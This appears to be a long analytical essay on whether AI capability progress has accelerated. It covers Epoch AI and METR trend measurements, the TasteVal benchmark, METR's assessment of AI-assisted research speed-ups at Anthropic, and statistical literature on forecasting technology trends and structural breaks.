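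In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve, including the t·log t curve and a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

The analysts judged each curve by its predictions. For the ECI, they fitted every curve to the data up to June 2024 and measured its errors over the next six months. They then added one more observation, refitted the curves and repeated the process. To check how stable the ranking was, they repeated the comparison, leaving out one observation at a time. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these reruns counted as one of the best.

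Accelerating trends did best on three of the four measures. Across those three, the best description was two separate lines, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem in text before answering) and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. On any single measure, several smooth curves did about as well. The ranking also rests on less evidence than the number of refits suggests, because there are fewer than four non-overlapping six-month periods between June 2024 and April 2026.

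A single straight line gave the best predictions on WeirdML. Models get five attempts to submit working code for each problem and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained their models for such conditions. But the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test had little power to find a break.

### Did reasoning models cause it?

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. That is five months after Epoch AI's best estimate of the break date and more than three weeks after the end of its 90% interval. Epoch AI describes the break and the release as roughly coinciding.

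The mismatch may come from forcing the lines to meet. In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to 13 record-setting reasoning models and 10 record-setting models of the older kind. The reasoning line rises by 14 points a year and the other by 6. On the day o1-preview came out, the reasoning line was 4.7 points higher. Extended backwards, the two lines cross in early February 2024. If the lines are forced to meet, a real jump in September 2024 followed by faster growth could therefore look like a change in slope several months earlier.

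But progress also seems to have sped up among non-reasoning models. Their slope of 6 points a year depends heavily on GPT-4, again because it came almost a year before the next record. A line through the other nine, from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, rises by about 11 points a year. By that comparison, most of the faster growth was already present in models without the new training method.

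Evidence from a different kind of test favours the reasoning explanation. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured how well models answer questions from 43 benchmarks without writing out intermediate steps. Under that restriction, the time horizon has doubled about once a year since 2019, and GPT-5.5 reaches only about three minutes. METR's measure, which lets models write as much as they need, has recently doubled every few months. The two findings are compatible if the acceleration came from better use of written steps, rather than from the ability to write them, which older models also had.

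Epoch AI is cautious about what caused the break. Heavier use of reinforcement learning, more computation per answer and the written reasoning itself all arrived within a few months of one another, so the timing of a break is not enough to separate their effects. The labels for reasoning models are also approximate. For the September analysis, Epoch AI counted every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, which leaves no later non-reasoning models for comparison.

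The reasoning line has stayed straight since September 2024, but that rules out only a large second break. The 13 records scatter around the line by about 1.2 points. With so few records over 21 months, a test for a change in slope at a known midpoint would reach 80% power only if growth changed by about 7 points a year or more. The test would probably have missed a one-third rise in growth, from 14 to about 19 points a year.

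### METR's time horizon and its changing test suite

METR's first hint of faster growth, in early 2025, was a doubling time of three to five months since 2024, against seven months over the whole record. *METR Time Horizons* counts only six data points behind it. Later models strengthened the case. When METR switched to its enlarged test suite in January 2026, it published doubling times for several starting dates:

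| Models released since | Doubling time on the old suite | Doubling time on the new suite |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Both suites show faster growth in the later periods, so the new tasks enlarged the acceleration but did not create it. Between the March and November 2023 versions of GPT-4, the time horizon rose from 5.4 to 8.5 minutes (57%) on the old suite and from 3.5 to 3.6 minutes on the new one. From the November version to GPT-5 in August 2025, it doubled every 159 days on the old suite and every 109 days on the new one. The old values therefore show moderate growth that speeds up, while the new values show a year of stagnation followed by a steep climb.

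A related problem affects the first row of the table. METR did not retest the three oldest models, so it joined their old values to new values for all later models. The doubling time stayed the same, but the combined series is slightly less straight. Because the new suite lowered the estimates for GPT-4, joining the values just before that model flattens the early part of the curve, shortly before growth speeds up.

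Changing the software that runs the tests can also shift the data points. In METR's comparison on identical tasks, o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 122 minutes with the old software. With the new software, they had 78 and 164 minutes, so the improvement from o3 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 30% to about 110%. METR attributes most of the revisions in its new series to the tasks and to random variation between runs, and it found very similar results when it ran the new task suite on both the old and new software. Still, an analyst testing for a break in the last few points has to allow for errors of this size.

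Some errors affect only the most capable models. Human workers had completed 5 of the new suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so METR estimated how long the other 26 would take. If those estimates were too high, the time horizons of recent models would be too long, and progress would appear to accelerate. A mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 had this effect. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) attributes it to the regularization, a penalty that keeps fitted parameters from becoming extreme. Correcting it cut recent time horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling. It would lengthen the doubling time since 2024 by less than 5%, but it could determine whether one or two new models appear to lie above the trend.

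Too few hard tasks can have the opposite effect, because the estimate then depends on extending a fitted curve beyond the data. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the enlarged suite "nearly saturated", and the shortage of hard tasks is why its measurements are reliable only up to 16 hours. If growth sped up or slowed down after models reached this limit, the series could not reliably show it.

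Critics disagree about how much the existing data points can support. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the most important range in 2025, tasks of one to four hours, contained only 14 tasks. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* argues that the confidence intervals are too wide to show the trend over short periods, because even models that clearly differ in ability have overlapping intervals. This somewhat overstates the problem, because METR tests models on largely the same tasks. An unusually easy selection therefore raises many scores together, which distorts the differences between models less than it distorts the scores themselves. But METR (2026), in a note by one of the measure's main authors, agrees that many people overstate the precision of the estimates. The title of another essay, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, makes a complaint about the shape of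 the growth curve that also applies to the ECI.

Analysts may also never report a break during a steady acceleration if they keep updating the baseline growth rate with recent data, because the baseline then rises along with the current rate. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) therefore recommends fixing the baseline period. It discusses company rules that depend on a change of pace, including one that applies when a model causes AI progress to run at least five times faster than trend for at least three months.

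To check for such a change, the paper proposes comparing a company's latest leading model with its predecessor. That comparison would be extremely noisy on the ECI. Between consecutive OpenAI models on Epoch AI's list of reasoning records, growth ranges from under 2 points a year (GPT-5 to GPT-5 Pro) to 30 points a year (GPT-5.3 Codex to GPT-5.4 Pro), even though all four models lie close to a line that rises 14 points a year.

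### TasteVal: a break in one measure but not in another

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a newer benchmark, gives a much stronger test result. It measures how well models choose experiments in AI research. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a second AI system, the same in every run, writes and runs the code. The benchmark has eight tasks, and each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computation on one graphics chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline.

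Every run received two scores. The performance multiplier compares the model's final result with the expert's, and the compute multiplier compares how much computation each needed to reach the same result. A model that takes 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40 has a compute multiplier of 2.

The trend analysis included 17 frontier models. Jaffe and Sherburn ran a sup-F search, fitting separate lines before and after each release date that left at least three models on each side. They calculated p-values from a bootstrap of 3,000 artificial series, made by resampling the residuals from a single fitted line.

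| | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Largest F | 26.5 | 7.2 |
| p-value | below 0.001 | 0.12 |
| Doubling time before the break | 14.0 months | no significant break |
| Doubling time after the break | 3.0 months | no significant break |
| Doubling time over the whole record | not applicable | 14.6 months |

Both searches peaked on 11 December 2025, the release date of GPT-5.2. The performance result also shows why short records need their own thresholds. The 5% threshold from Andrews's table would be about 5.9, so an analyst using it would have reported a second break. But chance produced an F of 7.2 or more in 12% of the artificial series.

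The evidence for a break in the compute multiplier is strong, but the break's date and the doubling times before and after it are less certain. Only six models precede the break, and the 95% interval for the doubling time is 6.6 to 54 months before it and 1.7 to 5.0 months after. When Jaffe and Sherburn resampled the tasks and runs, the search chose the same break date in 48% of cases and usually a nearby release in the rest. Without the two newest models, a break remained significant in 82% of resamples. The artificial series have independent errors, but all 11 models after the break come from OpenAI or Anthropic, and successive models from one company probably share some strengths.

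The method of measurement also changes within this series. No single reference works for both GPT-4 and the best models of 2026, so Jaffe and Sherburn compared older models with GPT-4, later ones with the human experts and the newest with Claude Opus 5, then converted all the results to one scale. A bad conversion could create a false break where one reference replaces another, but the switches came around December 2024 and June 2026, well away from the estimated break. When they compared every model directly with the experts, the break still appeared in at least 91% of resamples.

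The two measures disagree partly because the same improvement can change one much more than the other. Research results usually improve quickly at first and then level off. If the expert's score barely rises in the last 20 hours, a model that does slightly better throughout can reach the expert's final score in half the time. From Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5, the performance multiplier rose by 13%, from 1.01 to 1.14, while the compute multiplier rose from 0.84 to 2.30. Someone who wants to know how much computation AI could save in research needs the compute multiplier, but its rise doesn't mean that the quality of the final results has also started to improve faster.

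The lack of a significant break in performance is weak evidence that the pace of improvement stayed the same. With 17 models and wide differences between tasks, the test could easily have missed a moderate acceleration. Its largest F statistic did fall on the same date.

General capability showed no visible break at that point. GPT-5.2 Pro, released on the same day as GPT-5.2, lies almost exactly on Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models. When Jaffe and Sherburn plotted the compute multiplier against the ECI instead of time, they still found a break at GPT-5.2 (p = 0.003). The multiplier doubled with every 15.7 ECI points before the break and every 4.6 points after it. The break therefore seems to be specific to this skill, or to this way of measuring it.

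### Do the measures agree only because they share benchmarks?

Three of Epoch AI's four measures accelerated, but these results are not fully independent, because the mathematics index and the ECI both use data from Epoch AI's benchmark archive. If developers had accidentally trained on some of those problems in 2024, both measures could have shown a break without any change in ability. If the errors of each pair of the three measures had a correlation of 0.8, the three together would provide about as much information as 3/(1 + 2 × 0.8), or 1.15, independent measures.

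It is also not entirely clear what a combined index measures. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that structural and predictive tests of validity give conflicting results for economic benchmarks of frontier AI.

METR's time horizon is a better check because METR has its own tasks and runs its own tests. When Epoch AI applied its kink search to the old version of that series, it found a 40% acceleration in October 2024. The ECI also shows an acceleration, but the METR change is smaller and its date falls outside the ECI's 90% interval for the break. An error in the shared benchmarks is therefore unlikely to explain the whole acceleration.

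The two measures still aren't fully independent, because both follow many of the same models, so a few unusually strong releases would bend both trends at once. Developers could also have trained specifically for this kind of test. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the topics of METR's tasks are public, so a company could improve its result without meaning to. Epoch AI observes that all three accelerating measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works well. Better scores from such training may reflect real ability at those tasks, but they are poor evidence of an equal acceleration elsewhere. The straight trend on WeirdML is consistent with that explanation, but its record is too short to give much support.

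TasteVal's tasks are unpublished, so models are less likely to have trained on them. But its results can't confirm the 2024 break, because the search had to leave three models before any break. The first three were GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1, so the earliest break it could find was at the release of o3 in April 2025.

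## What data from inside a developer add

A public list of scores can show that AI progress sped up, but it rarely shows why, and the cause largely determines how long the faster pace can last. A dozen scores could fit either of two explanations. The company may have moved spare computing power into a new training method, in which case the extra growth ends when the spare power runs out, as *METR Time Horizons* expects with reinforcement learning. Or the company's own AI models may be doing more of the research, in which case growth may keep rising as the models improve, and a straight line through the recent scores would underestimate later ones.

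Developers hold records that could help separate the two, such as the scores of unreleased models and the computing power used in each training run. In autumn 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, let METR examine many of these records.

### When a break date matches an event

In AI, analysts can almost always find an important event that happened at about the same time as a break, and they often use it to explain the break. If 12 notable events a year fall at random, there is an 86% chance that at least one lies within a month of any given date. Epoch AI's 2024 break and the first reasoning models were five months apart. Even if only two major events a year fell at random, there would be an 81% chance of at least one within five months of a given date.

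The search method can also guarantee that a break matches a model release. The TasteVal search tested only release dates as possible break dates, so any break it found had to fall on one.

A placebo test is a fairer check. The analyst repeats the calculation at dates when nothing relevant happened and counts how many show a change at least as large as the one at the real date. If several do, ordinary variation is enough to explain the change. If nothing changed at the real date, it would rank first among 20 dates only 5% of the time.

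It also helps to compare series that the suspected cause should affect to different degrees. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) used January 2026 as a date when AI's help might start to show in public records of discoveries. Discoveries of software vulnerabilities had accelerated sharply and mathematical discoveries somewhat, while discoveries of optimizations showed no dramatic change. This unevenness counts against a cause that speeds up all research equally. It doesn't establish that AI was responsible, because more people may have started looking for vulnerabilities. The records exclude anything that AI companies discovered and kept to themselves.

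The growth of a total can speed up even when each of its parts keeps growing at the same rate. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized 8-fold in 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's 10-fold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose. If Anthropic starts with a tenth of the two companies' combined revenue, and OpenAI grows at a steady 3.5-fold a year and Anthropic at 10-fold, the total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

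The same thing can happen in a frontier series of capability scores. Suppose one developer leads a rival by 10 points and gains 10 points a year, while the rival gains 20. The rival takes the lead after a year, and the top score then rises twice as fast. The series has a sharp kink even though neither developer changed pace. Data from a single developer avoid this problem.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

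METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published its assessment on 5 November. uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces the public report in German, and the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes long passages in English.

METR saw Anthropic's benchmark scores for internal models, training compute figures, headcounts, code output, spending on AI agents, and the history of its efficiency gains. METR's researchers also interviewed about 15 key staff and met frequently with the two employees they considered best informed about measuring AI's effect on research. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

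The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR describes this as roughly two years of progress at the earlier rate in one year.

Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This range is rightly wider than the statistical interval, which covers uncertainty about the index's growth rate but not about whether the index measures the right thing.

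Two of METR's caveats suggest that 1.9 may be too high. The AECI concentrates on tasks whose results are easy to verify, and Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's normal pace was a quarter higher than the pace measured before October 2025, the acceleration ratio falls from 1.9 to about 1.5.

METR also lists reasons why its estimate could be too low. Some growth rates appear to have risen further in recent months, and the AECI has at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

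A placebo test would show how often Anthropic's progress varies this much from year to year, but the record is too short for one. The oldest model in METR's data is an unreleased one from 2022, which leaves at most about three earlier years to compare with the latest year. If the latest year were no different from the others, it would still be the fastest of the four one time in four. The narrower interval comes from assuming that scores scatter around two steady trends, so it would be too narrow if Anthropic's pace normally rises and falls over a year or so.

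The finding surprised METR, which had thought a marked acceleration unlikely because research tends to yield diminishing returns and depends on growth in computing power. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's team still disagreed after seeing the evidence, but most of those who worked on the project came to believe that the pace had roughly doubled. Because they began as sceptics, their conclusion is somewhat better evidence than the same conclusion from enthusiasts, although outsiders can't see most of what changed their minds.

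### One jump or a faster pace

As thezvi points out, one could argue from released models alone that capability jumped once, with Mythos, a much stronger model that Anthropic announced in spring 2026, and otherwise grew at its old rate. A lucky training run or a one-off increase in computing power could have caused such a level shift.

Three unreleased models make that account hard to maintain. After a single jump, they should have risen no faster than the old trend, but they did. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that they are codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and that they finished training in July, August–September and September–October 2026, respectively. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, a document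 in which the developer describes the model's abilities and risks. METR attributes its higher figure of 1.9 to the new models.

A few extra points can make a large difference at the end of a series. Suppose a developer releases five models, at months 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 after a suspected break. It also finishes three unreleased ones at months 9, 11 and 12, roughly matching the dates of METR's three if the count starts in October 2025. To separate a jump from a faster pace, an analyst can allow for a jump of any size and then estimate the growth rate after it. The precision of that estimate depends on how widely the dates spread around their average:

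information = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where tᵢ is the date of each model and t̄ is the average date. This sum is 40 for the five released models and 85.5 for all eight. The analyst has 60% more models but more than twice the information, and the margin of error on the later growth rate shrinks by about a third. With released models alone, an outside analyst would have to wait for the missing points until the company launched those models, if it ever did.

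Unreleased models can also introduce an error, because a developer finishes a model some time before the public sees it. If a chart dates released models by their launch and unreleased ones by the end of their training, the unreleased models appear too early relative to the rest. With a gap of two months, 14 months of progress would appear to take 12, and a constant pace would look like a 1.17-fold acceleration. A similar distortion arises if a series includes recent internal models but leaves out earlier ones. Neither error could easily explain a near-doubling on its own, but a two-month gap is worth correcting before anyone compares 1.7 with 1.9.

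### From a faster pace to its cause

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic was already increasing its training compute before October 2025, so steady compute growth is part of the old trend. Compute could explain a faster pace only if its growth had also sped up. An outsider could not have checked this from benchmark scores, and ruling out this explanation is one of the clearest gains from METR's access.

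Ruling out one cause does not show that AI is responsible, because Anthropic could also have hired more researchers, found better data or made discoveries that owed little to AI. METR concludes that AI assistance is now the largest cause, and Infobae reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to it, with a great deal of uncertainty. If the pace has doubled, AI adds about 0.8 times the old rate and other causes add about 0.2, so without AI, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate.

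Any estimate of AI's percentage share of the acceleration depends on how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI, which nobody can observe. If Anthropic's pace doubled but would have fallen to 0.8 times its old rate without AI because research was getting harder, AI added 1.2 times the old rate, or 120% of the net acceleration. If new staff and better data alone would have raised the pace to 1.5 times the old rate, AI contributed only half of the acceleration. METR's internal records can narrow the range of plausible estimates, but they can't determine the true figure.

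The dates also fit the AI explanation less well than the headline figures suggest. METR thinks that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the faster growth began, and that AI assistance became the main cause later. The Indian Express also reports that AI's contribution grew over time. A single straight line fitted to the data after October 2025 can therefore hide a change in the main cause. An analyst who found the break in public data and attributed all of the faster growth to AI would have been wrong about how it began, even if AI now accounts for most of the extra growth.

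This handover makes the new pace harder to extrapolate. If AI assistance is the main cause and becomes more effective with each model, Anthropic's growth rate should continue to rise, but it should fall if an essential input runs short. Researchers use feedback models of AI research to examine the first possibility in detail. METR found no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power over the next 12 months. But it changed its view of individual bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and it has little confidence in its current view.

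So far the models mostly assist Anthropic's researchers, who remain in charge of the work. Staff told METR that contributions made entirely by AI were not yet the main reason research had sped up, though METR saw signs that such contributions would soon matter more.

### What staff say about their own speed

Employees gave much higher figures than the benchmark scores. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

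METR treats these polls as very weak evidence because staff answered with little effort and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster in proportion. Suppose a company's progress is proportional to staff productivity raised to the power w, where w is the weight of staff effort relative to other inputs, such as computing power for experiments. If w is 0.28, a 12-fold gain in productivity doubles progress. If w is 0.5, a fourfold gain is enough, and the staff's 12-fold estimate would be too high by a factor of three. The polls cannot distinguish these cases, so their agreement with a doubled pace adds little evidence that the pace doubled.

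People can misjudge how much AI helps them. In a randomized trial covered in METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), developers felt faster with AI but took 19% longer to finish their tasks. AI tools and the ways people use them have changed since, so the trial is poor evidence about AI's effect in 2026. Its finding that self-reports can be wrong is more likely to still hold.

Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat the measurement with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. It again randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI, and paid participants $50 an hour. METR (2026) reports that the wider use of AI had by then made productivity on individual tasks harder to measure. Researchers may therefore be losing their cleanest way to check self-reports just as the claimed gains become large.

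Survey answers also depend on what the question asks. When METR (2026) surveyed people about their use of AI, the median participant reported working three times as fast, but estimated that the value of their work had risen by a factor of 1.4 to 2. Participants recalled a factor of 1.3 for March 2025, reported 2 for March 2026 and predicted 2.5 for March 2027. METR found tentative reasons to doubt even the value estimates.

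Counts of finished work avoid some of these problems. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa, whose argument METR's *Notes* summarizes, calculates that under standard economic assumptions this implies coding agents alone give individual researchers a gain of more than 2 times. The count doesn't depend on anyone's memory or mood, but converting code to research output requires assumptions much like the weight w above. Code also takes less effort to write than it did, so developers may now merge code they would once have thought not worth writing.

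### Anthropic's own figures and the redacted evidence

Anthropic's published estimates rose in the months before METR's report, though they do not all measure the same thing:

| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Risk Report, August 2026 | Research significantly faster with AI, but probably not yet twice as fast as without it |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September 2026 | Speed-up of at least 1.5 times |
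| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | Acceleration of about 1.7 times |
| METR's assessment, November 2026 | AECI growth 1.9 times the earlier rate |

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports the August figure, which compares research with AI to the same research without it. METR's 1.9 compares recent progress with past progress, whatever the cause. Both could be true, since METR attributes only part of the acceleration to AI. The 1.7 and 1.9 figures come from overlapping data, and 1.7 lies well inside METR's interval for the 1.9 figure, so the increase is not evidence that Anthropic sped up further between the two publications.

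The estimate grew when METR added the latest models, which is still weak evidence against a lucky run explaining most of the first estimate's size.

Outsiders cannot repeat the calculation as they can with Epoch AI's public scores. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose how far they depended on redacted material. METR acknowledges that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

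ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give competitors "a roadmap for others to go faster". The concern about helping competitors is plausible, since an explanation of what sped up one company might well help others. But by the same reasoning, a company has a stronger case for keeping the evidence secret when it understands its acceleration better.

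METR has some independence from the companies it evaluates. It accepts no payment for this work, although the companies give it access to their models and free usage (Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). In May 2026, it judged that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research (METR, 2026). One objection was that a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions provided little evidence about the level of risk.

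McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. He promised a company analysis in the following weeks, which would include where Anthropic stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing dangerous capabilities. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". If a threshold is near a doubling, METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 includes values on both sides of it, so judging whether Anthropic has crossed it depends heavily on evidence that only the company and its evaluators have seen.

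## How well past trends have forecast later progress

Forecasters rarely know whether a break is coming, and the tests usually detect one only after several measurements of the new trend. But forecasters can measure how far off simple trend extensions have been in past records, both with and without breaks. To do this, researchers make hindcasts, which are forecasts that use only the data available at a past date, and score them against what followed.

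### Hindcasts for 62 technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested how well six formulas forecast the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to chemicals and beer. They collected yearly cost and production figures covering 10 to 39 years for each technology. At each of a series of dates, they fitted the formulas to the earlier data, forecast the later costs and recorded the errors.

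Two of the formulas represent rival ideas about what drives progress. In the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each year. In Wright's law, it falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

Moore's law: cost = B·e^(−at)

Wright's law: cost = B·x^(−w)

Here t is time, x is the total number of units made so far, and B, a and w are constants estimated from the record. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but those from Moore's law were almost as good because production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. If x grows as e^(gt), Wright's law becomes Moore's law with a = w·g.

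Forecasts were typically off by about 10% after one year, a factor of 1.5 after ten years and a factor of 3 after twenty. These figures follow from a statistical model that Nagy and colleagues fitted to 37,745 forecast errors. In the model, the square root of the error, measured in powers of ten, starts at 0.16 to 0.19 and grows by about 0.025 a year. A formula that combined time and production fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that the team dropped it from the comparison.

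If production starts to grow twice as fast, Wright's law predicts that cost will also fall twice as fast, while Moore's law predicts that cost will keep falling at the same rate. Cost may therefore break from its trend over time while keeping a steady relationship with production. Forecasting with Wright's law is harder, because the forecaster must also predict production. Hindcasts usually omit this step. For example, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) assumes that cumulative production is known in advance.

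### How fast the error should grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large forecast errors should be and compared the answer with hindcasts for 53 technologies, mostly from the same database. They modelled the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, so each yearly change is the average change, μ, plus a random shock with standard deviation K. The forecaster estimates μ as the average of the last m yearly changes, then extends that rate for τ years from the latest value. The error has two parts:

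error = τ·(true μ − estimated μ) + the sum of the next τ shocks

The variance of the shocks adds up to K²τ. The estimate of μ has a variance of K²/m, and the forecast multiplies its error by τ, which adds K²τ²/m. The total is

error variance = K²·(τ + τ²/m)

With m = 5 and τ = 10, the expression in brackets is 10 + 100/5, or 30. Future shocks account for 10 of the 30, and uncertainty about the trend accounts for the other 20. The two parts are equal when τ equals m, so when a forecast looks further ahead than the record goes back, uncertainty about the trend contributes more to the expected error than future shocks do.

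| Past yearly changes used | Error variance 1 year ahead, in units of K² | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
| 16 | 1.1 | 6.6 | 16 | 45 |
| 33 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 13 | 32 |

Farmer and Lafond estimated that yearly changes in the natural log of solar module cost have a standard deviation of 0.15. The error in a ten-year forecast based on five yearly changes then has a standard deviation of 0.82, equivalent to a factor of 2.3 in cost. Using 33 changes reduces the factor to 1.7.

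To test the formula, they made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each from only five yearly changes. The errors grew with the horizon much as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula implied, even after allowing for having to estimate K.

Farmer and Lafond attribute the excess forecast error to correlated shocks, meaning that one year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. They added a parameter, θ, for the share of each shock that carries over into the next year's change. A value of 0.63 reproduced the errors, but direct estimates from the individual technologies averaged only about 0.25, and simulations with that value did not match the distribution of the errors. Short records give poor estimates of θ, so the gap may be due to estimation error. Changes in the underlying growth rates could also explain part of it, since they mention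 several clear structural breaks in their data.

But such breaks can't have been very frequent. Forecast errors shrank as the number of past changes used rose from 4 to 16, roughly as they would if growth rates were constant. If the trends had changed every few years, older data would soon have stopped improving the forecasts. Farmer and Lafond conclude that breaks in technology costs are not large and common enough to make forecasting impossible.

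Farmer and Lafond's sample may make extending trends look more reliable than it will be in the future. Many of the records cover only 15 or 20 years, which is too short to show much about breaks that happen once or twice a century. They also excluded 13 technologies whose costs had not fallen significantly over the whole record, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. A forecaster at the time could not have known which trends to leave out. Long records also dominate the set of forecasts. Judging by the record lengths in the paper, US milk alone accounts for about a fifth of them, although Farmer and Lafond found that giving every technology equal weight made no qualitative difference.

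The forecasts also tended to be slightly too optimistic at long horizons. The bias was not statistically significant for forecasts up to 11 years ahead, and few technologies had records long enough to test it beyond that. Experts have sometimes done much worse. Farmer and Lafond note that, for several decades, forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three.

### Which changes ruin a forecast

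In the error formula, μ is constant. If the growth rate changes by d just after the forecast is made, the forecast misses by an extra d·τ, regardless of how many years of past data it uses. Suppose a technology's yearly shocks have a standard deviation of a quarter of a doubling. With 16 past yearly changes, the error of a four-year forecast has a standard deviation of 0.56 doublings. If growth then rises from one doubling a year to two, the forecast will be too low by about four doublings, or seven times that standard deviation.

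The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry have argued since the late 1990s that shifts in the average level or growth rate of a series cause most serious forecast failures. *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) sets out the argument and defines a forecast failure as performance significantly worse than the forecaster had reason to expect.

By that definition, a wrong model does not necessarily fail. If a model leaves out an important variable that keeps fluctuating around the same average, its forecasts will be less precise than they could be, but no less precise than its fit to past data would suggest. A model that described the past perfectly will still fail if the long-run average moves, and its forecasts will keep missing in the same direction until the forecaster changes the model. If the model's other coefficients change but the average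 stays the same, the errors get larger but are not consistently too high or too low.

The effect of a level shift depends on where the forecast starts. Farmer and Lafond start from the latest measurement, so their forecasts include any jump immediately, but the jump still distorts the estimated growth rate. With m = 5, a one-off jump of one doubling adds 0.2 doublings a year to the growth rate estimated in each of the next five years, which makes a ten-year forecast made in that period two doublings too high. Nagy and colleagues start from a fitted trend line, which responds more slowly to a jump. Solar costs had risen for a few years before their forecast, so the forecast began with a sharp one-year drop back to the old trend.

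Forecasters can also choose a method that adapts quickly. Castle and colleagues describe one that replaces the long-run growth rate with the latest observed growth, which in the random-walk model means setting m to 1. Its forecasts recover soon after a break but are noisier the rest of the time. The error variance is 2 units one year ahead, compared with 1.2 for m = 5, and 110 units ten years ahead, compared with 30. Castle and colleagues compare such methods to insurance, since the forecaster accepts extra noise in exchange for protection against a long run of one-sided errors. The method does not predict the break itself, so it helps only after the break has happened.

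### How much old data to keep

Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that when an analyst suspects a trend has recently broken, it is often a mistake to discard all the data from before the break. Old data bias the forecast towards the old trend, but discarding them leaves so few points that the estimate of the new trend may be poor.

For example, suppose a technology grew by one doubling a year for 12 years and has grown faster for the past three. Yearly growth varies around the average of each regime with a standard deviation, K, of half a doubling. The analyst averages the v₂ = 3 new yearly changes with v₁ old ones. If the growth rate rose by d, the expected squared error of the estimated growth rate is

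d²·(v₁/(v₁ + v₂))² + K²/(v₁ + v₂)

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the noise. The table gives the square root of the total, in doublings a year.

| Old years kept | Growth rose by 0.2 | Growth rose by 0.5 | Growth rose by 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| 12 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.81 |

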